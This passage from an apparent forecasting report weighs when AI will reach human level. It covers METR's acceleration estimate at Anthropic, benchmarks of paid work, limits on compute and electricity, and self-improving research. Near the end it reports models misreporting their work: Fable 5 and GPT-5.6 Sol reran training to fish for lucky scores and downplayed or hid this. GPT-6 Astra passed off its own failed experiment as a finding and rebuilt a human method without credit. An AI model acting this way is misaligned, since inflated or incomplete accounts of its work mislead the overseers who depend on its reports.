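| Extend the growth in how much AI speeds up staff, by their own reports | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising speed-up from each extra point on a combined benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
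| Use Davidson's simplified model of AI improving itself | During 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their earlier model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | Median February 2027 |

The dates agree closely, but the methods share much of their evidence. Most use METR's estimate for Anthropic, Anthropic's own figures, or reports from staff about their own productivity. If Anthropic is unusual, or its recent jump was a one-off, most of these dates are wrong in the same direction. METR also gave a wide range for the overall speed-up, from 1.3-fold to threefold. The February date is particularly sensitive to the evidence. When Lifland and colleagues also required the model to match a much smaller speed-up in May, the dates moved later, because the remaining runs tended to have slower growth.

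They cannot yet firmly explain why their earlier model missed the acceleration. They tried changing the model's input values and structure, but they call the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. This weakens the February date, because it comes from the same model after discarding the runs that did not fit.

The typical surviving run also implies that AI in September 2026 already had the research taste of a median human researcher. METR's tests of public models ten days later make that hard to believe. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied the limits of AI evaluation,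 was not surprised that they fell short on open-ended tasks.

The models are improving at this kind of work, though. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task. A year earlier, every model had been clearly below the bar. METR had too few such tasks for anyone to estimate a reliable doubling time for judgment.

### Shorter horizons inside the companies

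Ramez Naam, an author and investor, rejects the November forecast and the extrapolations from METR's chart. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with OpenAI's and Google's figures for how models perform on tasks that arise inside those companies. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. According to Faisal, Naam's figures for the internal horizons are about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google.

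A constant gap of this size would not delay AGI by much. If horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap is five doublings, or 20 months. Starting from Google's nine minutes in November 2026, a horizon of one working month is about ten doublings away. AI would reach it in early 2030 if horizons double every four months, in late 2032 if they double every seven months, and in early 2047 if they double every two years. Even the latest of these dates is more than twenty years before the 2070 to 2075 window.

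Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is growing. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend or "AI 2027" would predict. This is only four months of data from one company, but if the horizon keeps doubling more slowly on real work than on test tasks, the error in dates based on the tests will grow each year.

Naam also discusses three objections: the benchmark index behind the extrapolations may be the wrong one, Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals, and some of the tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could badly distort the result. If nobody can do 15 percent of the tasks that staff assign, a model has to succeed at 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. If more than 20 percent are impossible, no model can reach 80 percent.

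The objection about Anthropic is hard for outsiders to settle. Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on evidence from Anthropic, while Naam relies on evidence from OpenAI and Google, so both sides could be right about the companies they describe. Naam complains that Anthropic has published less detail than OpenAI and kept the most compelling evidence out of METR's report.

### What laboratory leaders say

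Some leaders of AI companies go further than any of these forecasters and say the change has already begun. On July 25, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Mapping Ignorance's *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026) quotes the remark and disputes it. In September, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, according to Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The newsletter, which is for AI engineers, declined to judge that claim, but it called the model a fully capable AI engineer after using it heavily.

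Neither remark includes a test that could settle a bet. LEAP's definition requires a model to outperform most professionals in every office occupation, and a model can be an excellent engineer without doing that. The remarks are useful mainly as evidence of what people with access to unreleased models believe.

Critics answer that these people profit from the belief. In a September 2026 opinion piece, *「超知能」近づく？* ("Is superintelligence near?"), Timnit Gebru and Emily M. Bender accuse AI companies of hype about approaching superintelligence. They argue that the hacking incents of the preceding months mostly revealed poor security, and that the celebrated mathematical results were less novel than they looked. They also object to talk of "runaway" models, because it shifts responsibility from a company to its product. The point about incentives is fair, but the one about mathematics is weaker,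 because OpenAI's unit distance result in May was new, though it used existing tools.

An executive who benefits from predicting that AGI will arrive soon may still be right, but the prediction is weak evidence. Suppose an executive would say AGI is imminent 90 percent of the time if it were, and 70 percent of the time if it were not. Someone who started at even odds should move only to 56 percent after hearing the statement. Kokotajlo and colleagues similarly give little weight to the views of company researchers, but point out that if nobody at the companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one will arrive by then.

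The charge of self-interest applies less directly to METR, which does not sell models. But its assessment depended on Anthropic's cooperation, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers. That may well be true, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check much of the evidence behind the shortest timelines.

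## Whether success on tests means a machine can do whole jobs

METR's redacted evidence concerns models inside one company, but anyone can test released models. By December 2026, released models can do things that few people expected this decade. In November, an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis settled a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. GPT-6 Astra scored almost 98 percent on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics questions, according to Latent Space.

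Progress on ARC-AGI-3 has been even faster. In this test, a system gets unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions and must work out the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70 percent on the standard setup. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports 79 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

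Some people take gains like these as a sign that human-level AI is near. Researchers designed many of the tests to expose what machines could not do, and within months models have gone from failing to passing tests that have little in common. If that continues, models will soon pass them all. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", because it is far better at some things than at others.

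Others answer that a job is very different from a test. An employee has to be right nearly every time, know how the company works, get better over months and, in many jobs, use their hands. On this view a model could pass every written test and still be unable to hold an ordinary job.

### How much the setup matters

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software around it that manages its memory and tools. *Nvidia Puts Frontier AI in Open Hands* (Linford, 2026) recounts Nvidia's report in August that a custom harness had raised Claude Opus 5 from 30 percent to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3's public puzzles without any change to the model. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent in September also came from an adapted setup. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, thinks such a setup is fair if the product normally works that way, but says it makes comparisons with older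 models misleading. It adds that even the ARC Prize team cautioned against taking a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence.

Both sides can cite the Nvidia result. Opus 5 evidently already had the ability, so ordinary scores may understate what models can do. But people built the harness for one kind of puzzle. If engineers have to do the same for each of several hundred occupations, the machine isn't yet doing those occupations unaided. This objection will no longer apply once models can build their own harnesses for unfamiliar work, which may happen soon because building one is mostly programming.

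### Tests made from paid work

The Remote Labor Index, created by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, comes much closer to real employment. It consists of 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 each. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

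When the index appeared, the best agent succeeded at 2.5 percent of projects, or six. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the latest results, from July 2026. Claude Fable 5 succeeded at 15.8 percent, or 38 projects, about twice the rate of Opus 4.8. It failed at the rest despite having up to 24 hours per project, a computer with over thirty professional programs, and a second agent to criticize its drafts.

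Some of the failures would be easy to miss. When asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. A client would notice only on opening the 3D file. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI agent as the judge, the agent put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9 percent, compared with 6.3 percent from the human judges. The AI judge was bad at operating professional software, as were the agents it was grading.

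Failures also erase much of the price advantage. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project. If it spent the full budget every time, each acceptable project would cost about $950, because the client would also be paying for the failures. That is more than the $580 a professional's work was worth on average, and someone would still have to identify the acceptable projects. But $950 is well within the fivefold price limit in LEAP's definition of AGI, so the main obstacle is quality.

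The rate of improvement supports those who expect AGI soon. The odds of success rose about sevenfold in under a year, from 1:39 to roughly 1:5. Another sevenfold rise would bring the automation rate to about 58 percent, and one more after that would bring it to about 91 percent. These figures are not a forecast, because some of the gain came from a better setup and the remaining projects may be harder. But the low automation rate in July is weak evidence that AGI is decades away.

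The index also shows a weakness in forecasts based on METR's time horizons, because success on the freelance projects did not fall as the projects got longer. Models can fail to transcribe music that a professional would transcribe quickly, yet finish some coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours. A model could therefore have a time horizon of a year in software and still be unable to do an afternoon's work in another field. METR's chart remains good evidence for when an automated coder will arrive, but it is much weaker evidence for when AI will be able to do every office job.

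In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks of the kind its own employees do, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each task had a list of requirements that a human colleague would have to meet. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65 percent of them on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). But Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task, and the models may have met mainly the easier requirements, so the result does not mean that AI could do 65 percent of the work.

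When GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models, it allowed them so little text that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A competent researcher might also allow too little text, but would probably catch the mistake when a fifth of the results came back empty.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that these newer models and four others still did not meet Epoch's standard for an employee. The October scores, however, exclude a chart-making task that Epoch removed because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks once AI can do them, the average will stay low however much work AI takes over.

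### From most of a task to all of it

Scores are higher on some other tests of professional work. In Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 75.5 percent on tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting that take people several hours. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed this test and the Remote Labor Index and expected AI to become more useful in practice as scores on both improved. But they did not think even high scores would mean AI could do a whole profession, because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. Somebody has already decided what needs doing and collected the files, and that work is a large part of many jobs.

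A model can do most of the work on each task and still fully complete only a minority of them. EconoTimes' *Rox's Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026) describes a test in which the software company Rox gave 49 models 36 sales tasks. Most leading models averaged 85 to 91 percent, but the leaders fully completed only about 30 percent of the tasks. Rox designed the test and may profit from showing that general models fall short, but simple arithmetic gives a similar pattern. If a task has nine requirements and a model has an independent 88 percent chance of meeting each one, it will meet all nine about 32 percent of the time (0.88⁹).

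By the same arithmetic, if the model met each requirement 98 percent of the time, it would complete 83 percent of the tasks. This ten-point improvement would more than double the number of completed tasks, so employers could see little benefit for years and then a great deal within a few months. This is a good reason not to assume that today's modest effects on jobs will grow slowly.

A whole job sets an even higher standard. An employee with a 99 percent chance of avoiding a serious mistake on any given day has only an 8 percent chance of getting through 250 working days without one. People who make serious mistakes can keep their jobs because they or their colleagues notice the mistakes and they learn from them. A model that presents its own error as a discovery lacks that ability, and better average scores will not necessarily provide it.

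### Work that needs a body

None of these tests involves lifting, driving or repairing anything. Driverless cars are the most advanced example of AI doing a physical job in public. Google began its driverless car project in 2009, and in 2020 the project's successor, Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix. Robotaxis now carry paying passengers in several cities, but only in approved areas, and remote staff can advise them when they get stuck. After seventeen years, AI can do a taxi driver's job in some places and with some help. Driving is easier for a machine than many other physical jobs, since a car needs no hands and roads have rules.

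Robots are further behind, and none on the market can do the range of physical work that a plumber or a nurse does. In a survey that Wladawsky-Berger (2026) summarizes, respondents estimated the probabilities of several scenarios for 2030. In the fastest scenario, robots can work effectively in homes and factories anywhere in the world. Economists gave it a 14 percent chance, AI experts 16 percent, superforecasters 13 percent and the public 18 percent. These probabilities are small, but people who thought capable robots were half a century away would probably have given even smaller ones for a date about four years off.

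The driverless car may be a poor guide to how long other machines will take. Its developers had to be very cautious because a mistake could kill someone, and for most of the time they were developing it they lacked today's general models. A robot that folds laundry can fail thousands of times without hurting anyone. But a test of "every occupation" would also include many hospital tasks, which a robot could not safely fail that often.

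### Why the economy changes more slowly than the scores

Respondents in the same survey expected AI to advance much more than the economy. Economists gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, yet the median forecast in every group was annual US economic growth of only 2.5 percent. Even if AI progressed rapidly, experts expected growth of around 4 percent. One explanation was that past inventions took a long time to affect the economy.

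The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish improvements in AI methods from the products companies build with them and from people's use of those products. Each stage takes time. Companies have to find out where a product fails, retrain staff, reorganize their work and, in medicine or law, satisfy regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the large economic effects to take decades, as electricity's did, and expect people to spend more of their working time directing and checking AI. They also object to treating exam results as a measure of professional ability, since lawyers do much more than answer bar exam questions.

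Evidence from companies that use AI heavily supports much of this. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use its model Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and the most valuable uses often required a company to reorganize roles and workplaces. These companies were Anthropic's customers, so the average business has probably changed less.

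At Anthropic, people have become the bottleneck. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80 percent of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person, and that the median employee spent 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier.

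Suppose AI can do 32 hours of a 40-hour job almost instantly. The worker still has to do the other eight hours, so they can get at most five times as much done. If checking the AI's work takes another eight hours, the limit falls to two and a half times. Making the AI ten times faster would not raise that limit, because the worker would still need 16 hours.

The same thing happens across an economy, where the tasks AI cannot do come to take up most of the time and money. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas argue this way against predictions of explosive growth. Fortune (2026) reports their calculation that becoming ten times richer in 15 years would take growth of 16.6 percent a year. Moll lists five things that would all have to go right, including automation spreading far faster than it has in the past.

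People who expect AGI soon have a good reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Electric motors spread slowly because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around them. A machine that could do an entire office job would require much less redesign, since it could use the accounts, software and instructions the company already has for its staff. It could also help reorganize the company. Today's AI spreads slowly partly because it does only pieces of a job and needs someone to check them, so past experience with such tools may be a poor guide to how fast a machine that did the whole job would spread.

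The reply depends on AI becoming reliable enough to work without constant checking, which is the point in dispute. Anthropic's employees have begun to build tools for monitoring their agents instead of reading everything, much as managers do not read every email their staff send. If that works, human attention will be less of a limit, though it may remain one in fields where the law requires a person to take responsibility.

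Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, like Barnett's, could push back a forecast date for rapid economic growth by decades, but it has little bearing on when machines could first do the work.

### Present systems against the definitions

The four definitions of human-level AI put present systems at very different distances from the goal.

| Definition | Main things still missing | Distance |
|---|---|---|
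| HLMI, 2012–13 survey (most professions, typical human) | Reliability over a whole job; physical skill for some professions | Near for desk professions |
| AGI, LEAP (every mainly non-physical occupation) | Top-tenth quality in the weakest occupations | Fairly near, but uncertain |
| HLMI, 2023 survey (every task) | Reliability, hands and the last few tasks | Far |
| Full automation of labor, 2023 survey (every occupation) | Reliability, hands and the last few occupations | Far |

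Here, a definition is "near" if AI would meet it within several years at present rates of improvement, and "far" if something other than AI's office work has to improve first. Müller and Bostrom's definition seems closest to being met because it requires only the standard of a typical human and excludes the hardest professions. An AI that did superb work in law and programming but could not produce a decent animation would not meet LEAP's definition, so progress in AI's weakest field matters more there than progress in its strongest.

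For the two definitions from the 2023 survey, success in mathematics and coding is only indirect evidence. That success brings the date forward if AI researchers can soon design good robots and the software to control them. Otherwise, jobs such as plumbing and nursing could keep the date decades away, and the 2070 to 2075 window is much more plausible for these definitions than for LEAP's.

### A year of ordinary employment

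The clearest way to settle the disagreement would be to have AI work in varied jobs for a year. An independent group could draw 20 office occupations at random and find an employer for each. The AI would get the same accounts, training and manager as a new employee, but no harness built for that job. At the end of the year, reviewers would compare its work with that of people hired at the same time, without knowing which work came from the AI. Each employer would also decide whether to renew the contract at the market price.

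The rules would have to cover upgrades, since a company may release several models in a year. The fairest rule would probably allow any upgrade that all customers receive, but forbid the developer's engineers from training the AI on the particular job. The AI would be free to learn from its own work. An AI that learned nothing could still pass if its memory, instructions and general ability made up for it, which would show that continual learning wasn't necessary.

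Success in all 20 jobs would be very strong evidence that AI was close to LEAP's definition, though it would not prove that AI could do every office job. An AI that could not do 14 percent of occupations would have about a 5 percent chance of passing in a random sample of 20. In a sample of 60, an AI that could not do about 5 percent of occupations would have roughly the same chance. Reviewers would also have to compare the AI with the best tenth of professionals instead of ordinary new hires. For the 2023 definitions, the sample would have to include physical jobs.

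A failure would be harder to interpret, because AI might need one more year or thirty, so the group would have to repeat the trial every year. If employers renewed two contracts in the first year and nine in the second, people who took the test scores as a sign that human-level AI was near would have been roughly right. If the number stayed at two for ten years while models kept getting perfect scores on new tests, a date in the 2070s would look far more reasonable than it does now.

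## Whether AI progress will stall, continue or speed itself up

How soon AI could hold an ordinary job for a year depends on whether it keeps improving at its recent pace. Companies have kept up that pace by using several times more computing power each year and finding better algorithms. Computing power requires money and electricity, so its growth has to slow eventually. Better algorithms could make up for that, especially now that AI does part of the research. A date in the 2070s is likely only if the slowdown comes soon and AI's contribution to research stays small.

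### How fast the inputs grow

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) measures growth in effective compute by comparing a newer model with an older one. The growth is the factor by which a team would have had to increase the older model's computing power to match the newer model, if the team had kept the older algorithms and spent about three months adapting them to the larger scale.

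Epoch AI estimates the inputs separately. These growth rates come from its figures of 2024 and 2025.

| Input | Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train the largest models | 4- to 5-fold | About 1.5 years |
| Efficiency of language-model algorithms | About 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| Cost of the most expensive training runs | About 2.4-fold | 2.6 years |
| Computing power of all installed NVIDIA AI chips | About 2.3-fold | 2.8 years |
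| Electricity drawn by the largest training runs | About 2.1-fold | 3.1 years |
| Computing power per dollar | About 1.35-fold | 7.7 years |

Multiplying the first two rows gives growth of 12- to 15-fold a year, slightly above the 10.7-fold that Alexander reported for the years since Cotra's forecast. The hardware trend seems to have roughly held into 2026. If Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took about 10²⁷ operations to train, as the company's supply of chips suggests, it used about 3,200 times as much computing power as GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10²³ some six years earlier. Computing power would then have grown about 3.8-fold a year, slightly below the range in the table.

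### The limits of money and electricity

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether shortages of electricity, chips or training data, or delays inside very large clusters, would soon stop this growth. It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 200 times the estimate for Mythos. At 3.8-fold growth a year, training runs would take about four years to get that large, so the trend could plausibly last until the end of the decade.

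The cost of the largest training runs can't keep growing at its current rate much beyond the mid-2030s. If the most expensive run of 2026 costs $1 billion and the cost grows 2.4-fold a year, it will be about 1,100 times higher in 2034. A single run would then cost about 1 percent of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion today. If the 2026 run costs $5 billion instead, that point comes less than two years earlier. If the world is willing to spend 10 percent of its output on a run, the limit comes less than three years later.

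Total spending is much closer to its limit. If companies spend $600 billion on AI data centers in 2026, one more doubling would bring spending to 1 percent of world output, and at 2.4-fold growth a year it would reach 10 percent in three and a half years. After that, training runs could keep growing quickly for a while, but only if companies took chips away from customers and smaller experiments.

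Electricity gives a similar date. If a training run draws one gigawatt in 2026 and demand grows 2.1-fold a year, a run in 2034 would draw about 380 gigawatts. American power plants produce about 500 gigawatts on average. A company could spread the work over several countries, but power plants and transmission lines take years to build.

So far investors have had good reasons to keep paying. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he had data for. Growth rose largely because Anthropic became a larger part of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total would have grown faster even if neither company sped up. Anthropic cannot keep growing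 tenfold a year for long. At that rate its revenue would rise from $47 billion a year in May 2026 to $4.7 trillion in May 2028 and $47 trillion in May 2029, about two fifths of world output.

### Why an early slowdown can mean a late date

The slow view is a reasonable inference from these limits. If human-level AI needs some unknown amount of effective compute, the chance of reaching it in a given year depends on how much effective compute grows that year. Once growth slows, the yearly chance falls, and the remaining probability spreads over decades. Cotra gave much the same reason in 2022 for a forecast that flattened after 2040.

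Suppose someone thinks AGI will require between 1 and 10²⁰ times today's effective compute, and that each of the twenty tenfold increases in that range is equally likely to be the one that produces it. While effective compute grows tenfold a year, each year adds 5 percentage points to the chance that AGI has arrived. Eight such years, from 2027 through 2034, bring that chance to 40 percent. Then spending reaches its ceiling and growth slows to 1.6-fold a year, or about tenfold every five years, so each later year adds one percentage point. The median arrival date is the end of 2044, and the chance that AGI arrives from 2070 through 2075 is 6 percent.

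If AGI has not arrived by the start of 2035, the remaining 60 points of probability become the whole distribution, so this person should move their median to the end of 2064 and raise the chance for the 2070 to 2075 window to 10 percent. A forecaster who expects AGI fairly soon today could therefore expect it in the 2060s nine years from now without being inconsistent. For their median to be in 2072 already, they would have to spread the requirement over about 31 factors of ten, far more than the range of Cotra's main anchors.

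The example also assumes that algorithmic progress slows along with spending. Cheaper chips alone increase effective compute about 1.35-fold a year, so total growth of 1.6-fold leaves only 1.2-fold for algorithms, which have been improving threefold a year. If algorithms kept improving at that rate, effective compute would grow about fourfold a year even after spending stopped rising. The remaining 60 points would then be used up by 2054, with none left for the 2070s.

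There is good reason to think algorithmic progress would slow if spending grew more slowly, because companies have found better algorithms by paying for more researchers and more chips for their experiments. The argument about the 2070s therefore depends largely on whether AI could replace the extra spending.

### When AI research can sustain itself

Suppose AI does all the research at a company whose stock of chips is fixed. A new algorithm halves the computing power each AI researcher needs, so the same chips can run twice as many. The larger team starts on the next improvement, which is harder to find because the easier ones have already been found. Progress continues at the same pace if the larger team makes up for the greater difficulty.

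The condition for this is simple. Each doubling of the total research effort to date must yield at least one doubling of software efficiency. Economists often write the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of effort as *r*. Each successive doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next three follow this pattern:

| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
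|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

At *r* = 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 41 months, so something outside the formula would have to stop the process. At *r* = 0.5, progress would slow down even at a company whose researchers were all AIs. Published estimates of *r* are uncertain enough that the true value could be above or below 1.

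A shortage of chips for experiments makes the condition for acceleration harder to meet. Researchers have to test their ideas, so twice as many researchers sharing the same chips will not learn twice as much. In the Cobb-Douglas model, which is common in economics, research output depends on the product of labor and experiment compute, each raised to a power. If the two matter equally, doubling labor alone raises output only 1.41-fold. Labor then has to double twice to double output, so *r* has to exceed 2 instead of 1 for progress to accelerate.

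Better algorithms also reduce the compute that some experiments need, which lowers the requirement again. This helps most if researchers can learn what they need from small models. If an idea has to be tested at nearly the size of the newest model, as Erdil thinks many do, the compute needed for experiments grows as fast as the models do.

The feedback can matter for a date in the 2070s without being explosive. After spending levels off, algorithms would have to improve about eightfold a year, instead of threefold, to keep effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year. That is 1.9 times as many doublings per year. AI that doubled the speed of algorithmic research, and kept it doubled after the supply of new chips slowed, would cancel the slowdown that the slow view relies on.

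### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is the best evidence that something like this has begun. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's analysis of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged the ratio to be about 2 overall, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3.

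The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its rivals may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the present acceleration. On that basis, the estimate of 1.9 gives the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI that Lifland and colleagues used, while 1.4 gives a 1.3-fold speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) places 1.3 at the top of the range that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI.

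A single unusually large model could also look like an acceleration. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not account for the change, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at released models could still see one jump, at Mythos, with ordinary growth before and after it, but that Anthropic's unreleased models make this hard to believe.

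METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. This is directly relevant to whether a shortage of chips for experiments will limit progress, but outsiders can do little to check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. For readers who trust METR, the redacted evidence supports its conclusion but doesn't prove that chips won't become the limit.

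The acceleration may also have begun before METR's review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, although it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

### How much AI must be helping the researchers

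Cotra argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. If training compute is not growing faster than before, algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. At the growth rates Alexander reports, they would have to improve a little over three times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it.

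If labor and experiment compute matter equally, speeding up progress two- to threefold takes four to nine times as much effective labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so after several months the researchers need even more help to keep up the same pace. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now multiplies their labor by about ten. A tenfold gain means that each researcher gets ten days of thinking, reading and coding done in one day, not that each leads a team of ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold from the company's internal models.

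The result of this calculation depends heavily on the exponent. Before allowing for discoveries getting harder, the gain would be about three- to fivefold if labor counted for two thirds of research output, and eight- to 27-fold if it counted for one third.

The implied progress in algorithms is also hard to believe. Three times as many doublings a year would turn a threefold annual improvement into a 27-fold one. Anthropic may have managed that. Or points on the index may have become easier to gain, perhaps because companies now train models directly on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain. In that case the index would rise twice as fast without research speeding up nearly as much.

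Thomas Kwa of METR argues that the amount of code a company writes can overstate how much research it does, though some of his colleagues disagree. If coding used to take half of researchers' time, instant coding would let them finish at most twice as many projects. They could write far more than twice as much code, but the extra code would test ideas less worth testing.

### OpenAI's figures on its own researchers

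OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how its coding agents are changing its research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in March the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 23 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October they completed an estimated 46 percent. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

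OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the figures don't reflect only improvements in the models. People usually learn what an assistant does well and give it those tasks, which would raise the rate, but they also tend to try harder tasks as they grow more confident, which would lower it.

Agents' success varies greatly with the kind of work. From August to mid-October, they succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs and serves finished models. If a project needed one task of each kind, and the two outcomes were independent, agents would finish about 20 percent of such projects alone. People have to do the tasks that agents fail at, and a project can't finish until its slowest part is done.

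The agents also use a lot of computing power. At list prices, the median researcher's use in October was worth $2,400 a day, which comes to $600,000 over 250 working days. Use at the 90th percentile was worth $23,000 a day. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, but the chips that run agents cannot run experiments at the same time.

OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their frontier coding agents. The median researcher would have given up 30 percent of the team's compute or 40 percent of its headcount. If 60 percent of the staff with agents would do as well as the full staff without them, the agents multiply labor by about 1.7. That is far below Cotra's factor of ten, since a researcher who believed in a tenfold gain should have been willing to give up 90 percent of the headcount.

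The comparison is not quite fair to Cotra, because it involves a different company and the researchers may have imagined falling back on older agents, not losing agents altogether. People may also dislike saying that most of their colleagues are dispensable. But neither company has a reliable measure of the gain, and asking researchers what they would give up seems at least as informative as asking how much faster they are.

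### Whether AI can invent a training method

Full automation requires AI to find new ideas as well as carry out those of its users. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's attempt to test whether AI can do this. The researchers chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, which trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither Claude Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol had seen this method. The researchers gave each model 3,000 hours of GPU time, but no internet access, and asked it to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one.

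Neither came close to the human method's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of it, apparently by copying techniques it already had access to. But Sol's method slowed training, and at equal training time it achieved only 15 percent. The full report, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen 2026), puts Fable 5's share at 2 percent, which is practically no improvement.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by luck, and their reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate the score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own at all. A company that has to check every claim its AI researchers make will save much less time than you would expect from the number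 of experiments they run.

The training data for two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably included the human method. Neither model fully reproduced its gains, so a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method, without crediting it, while Fable 5.1 tried the method and abandoned it after several bad results.

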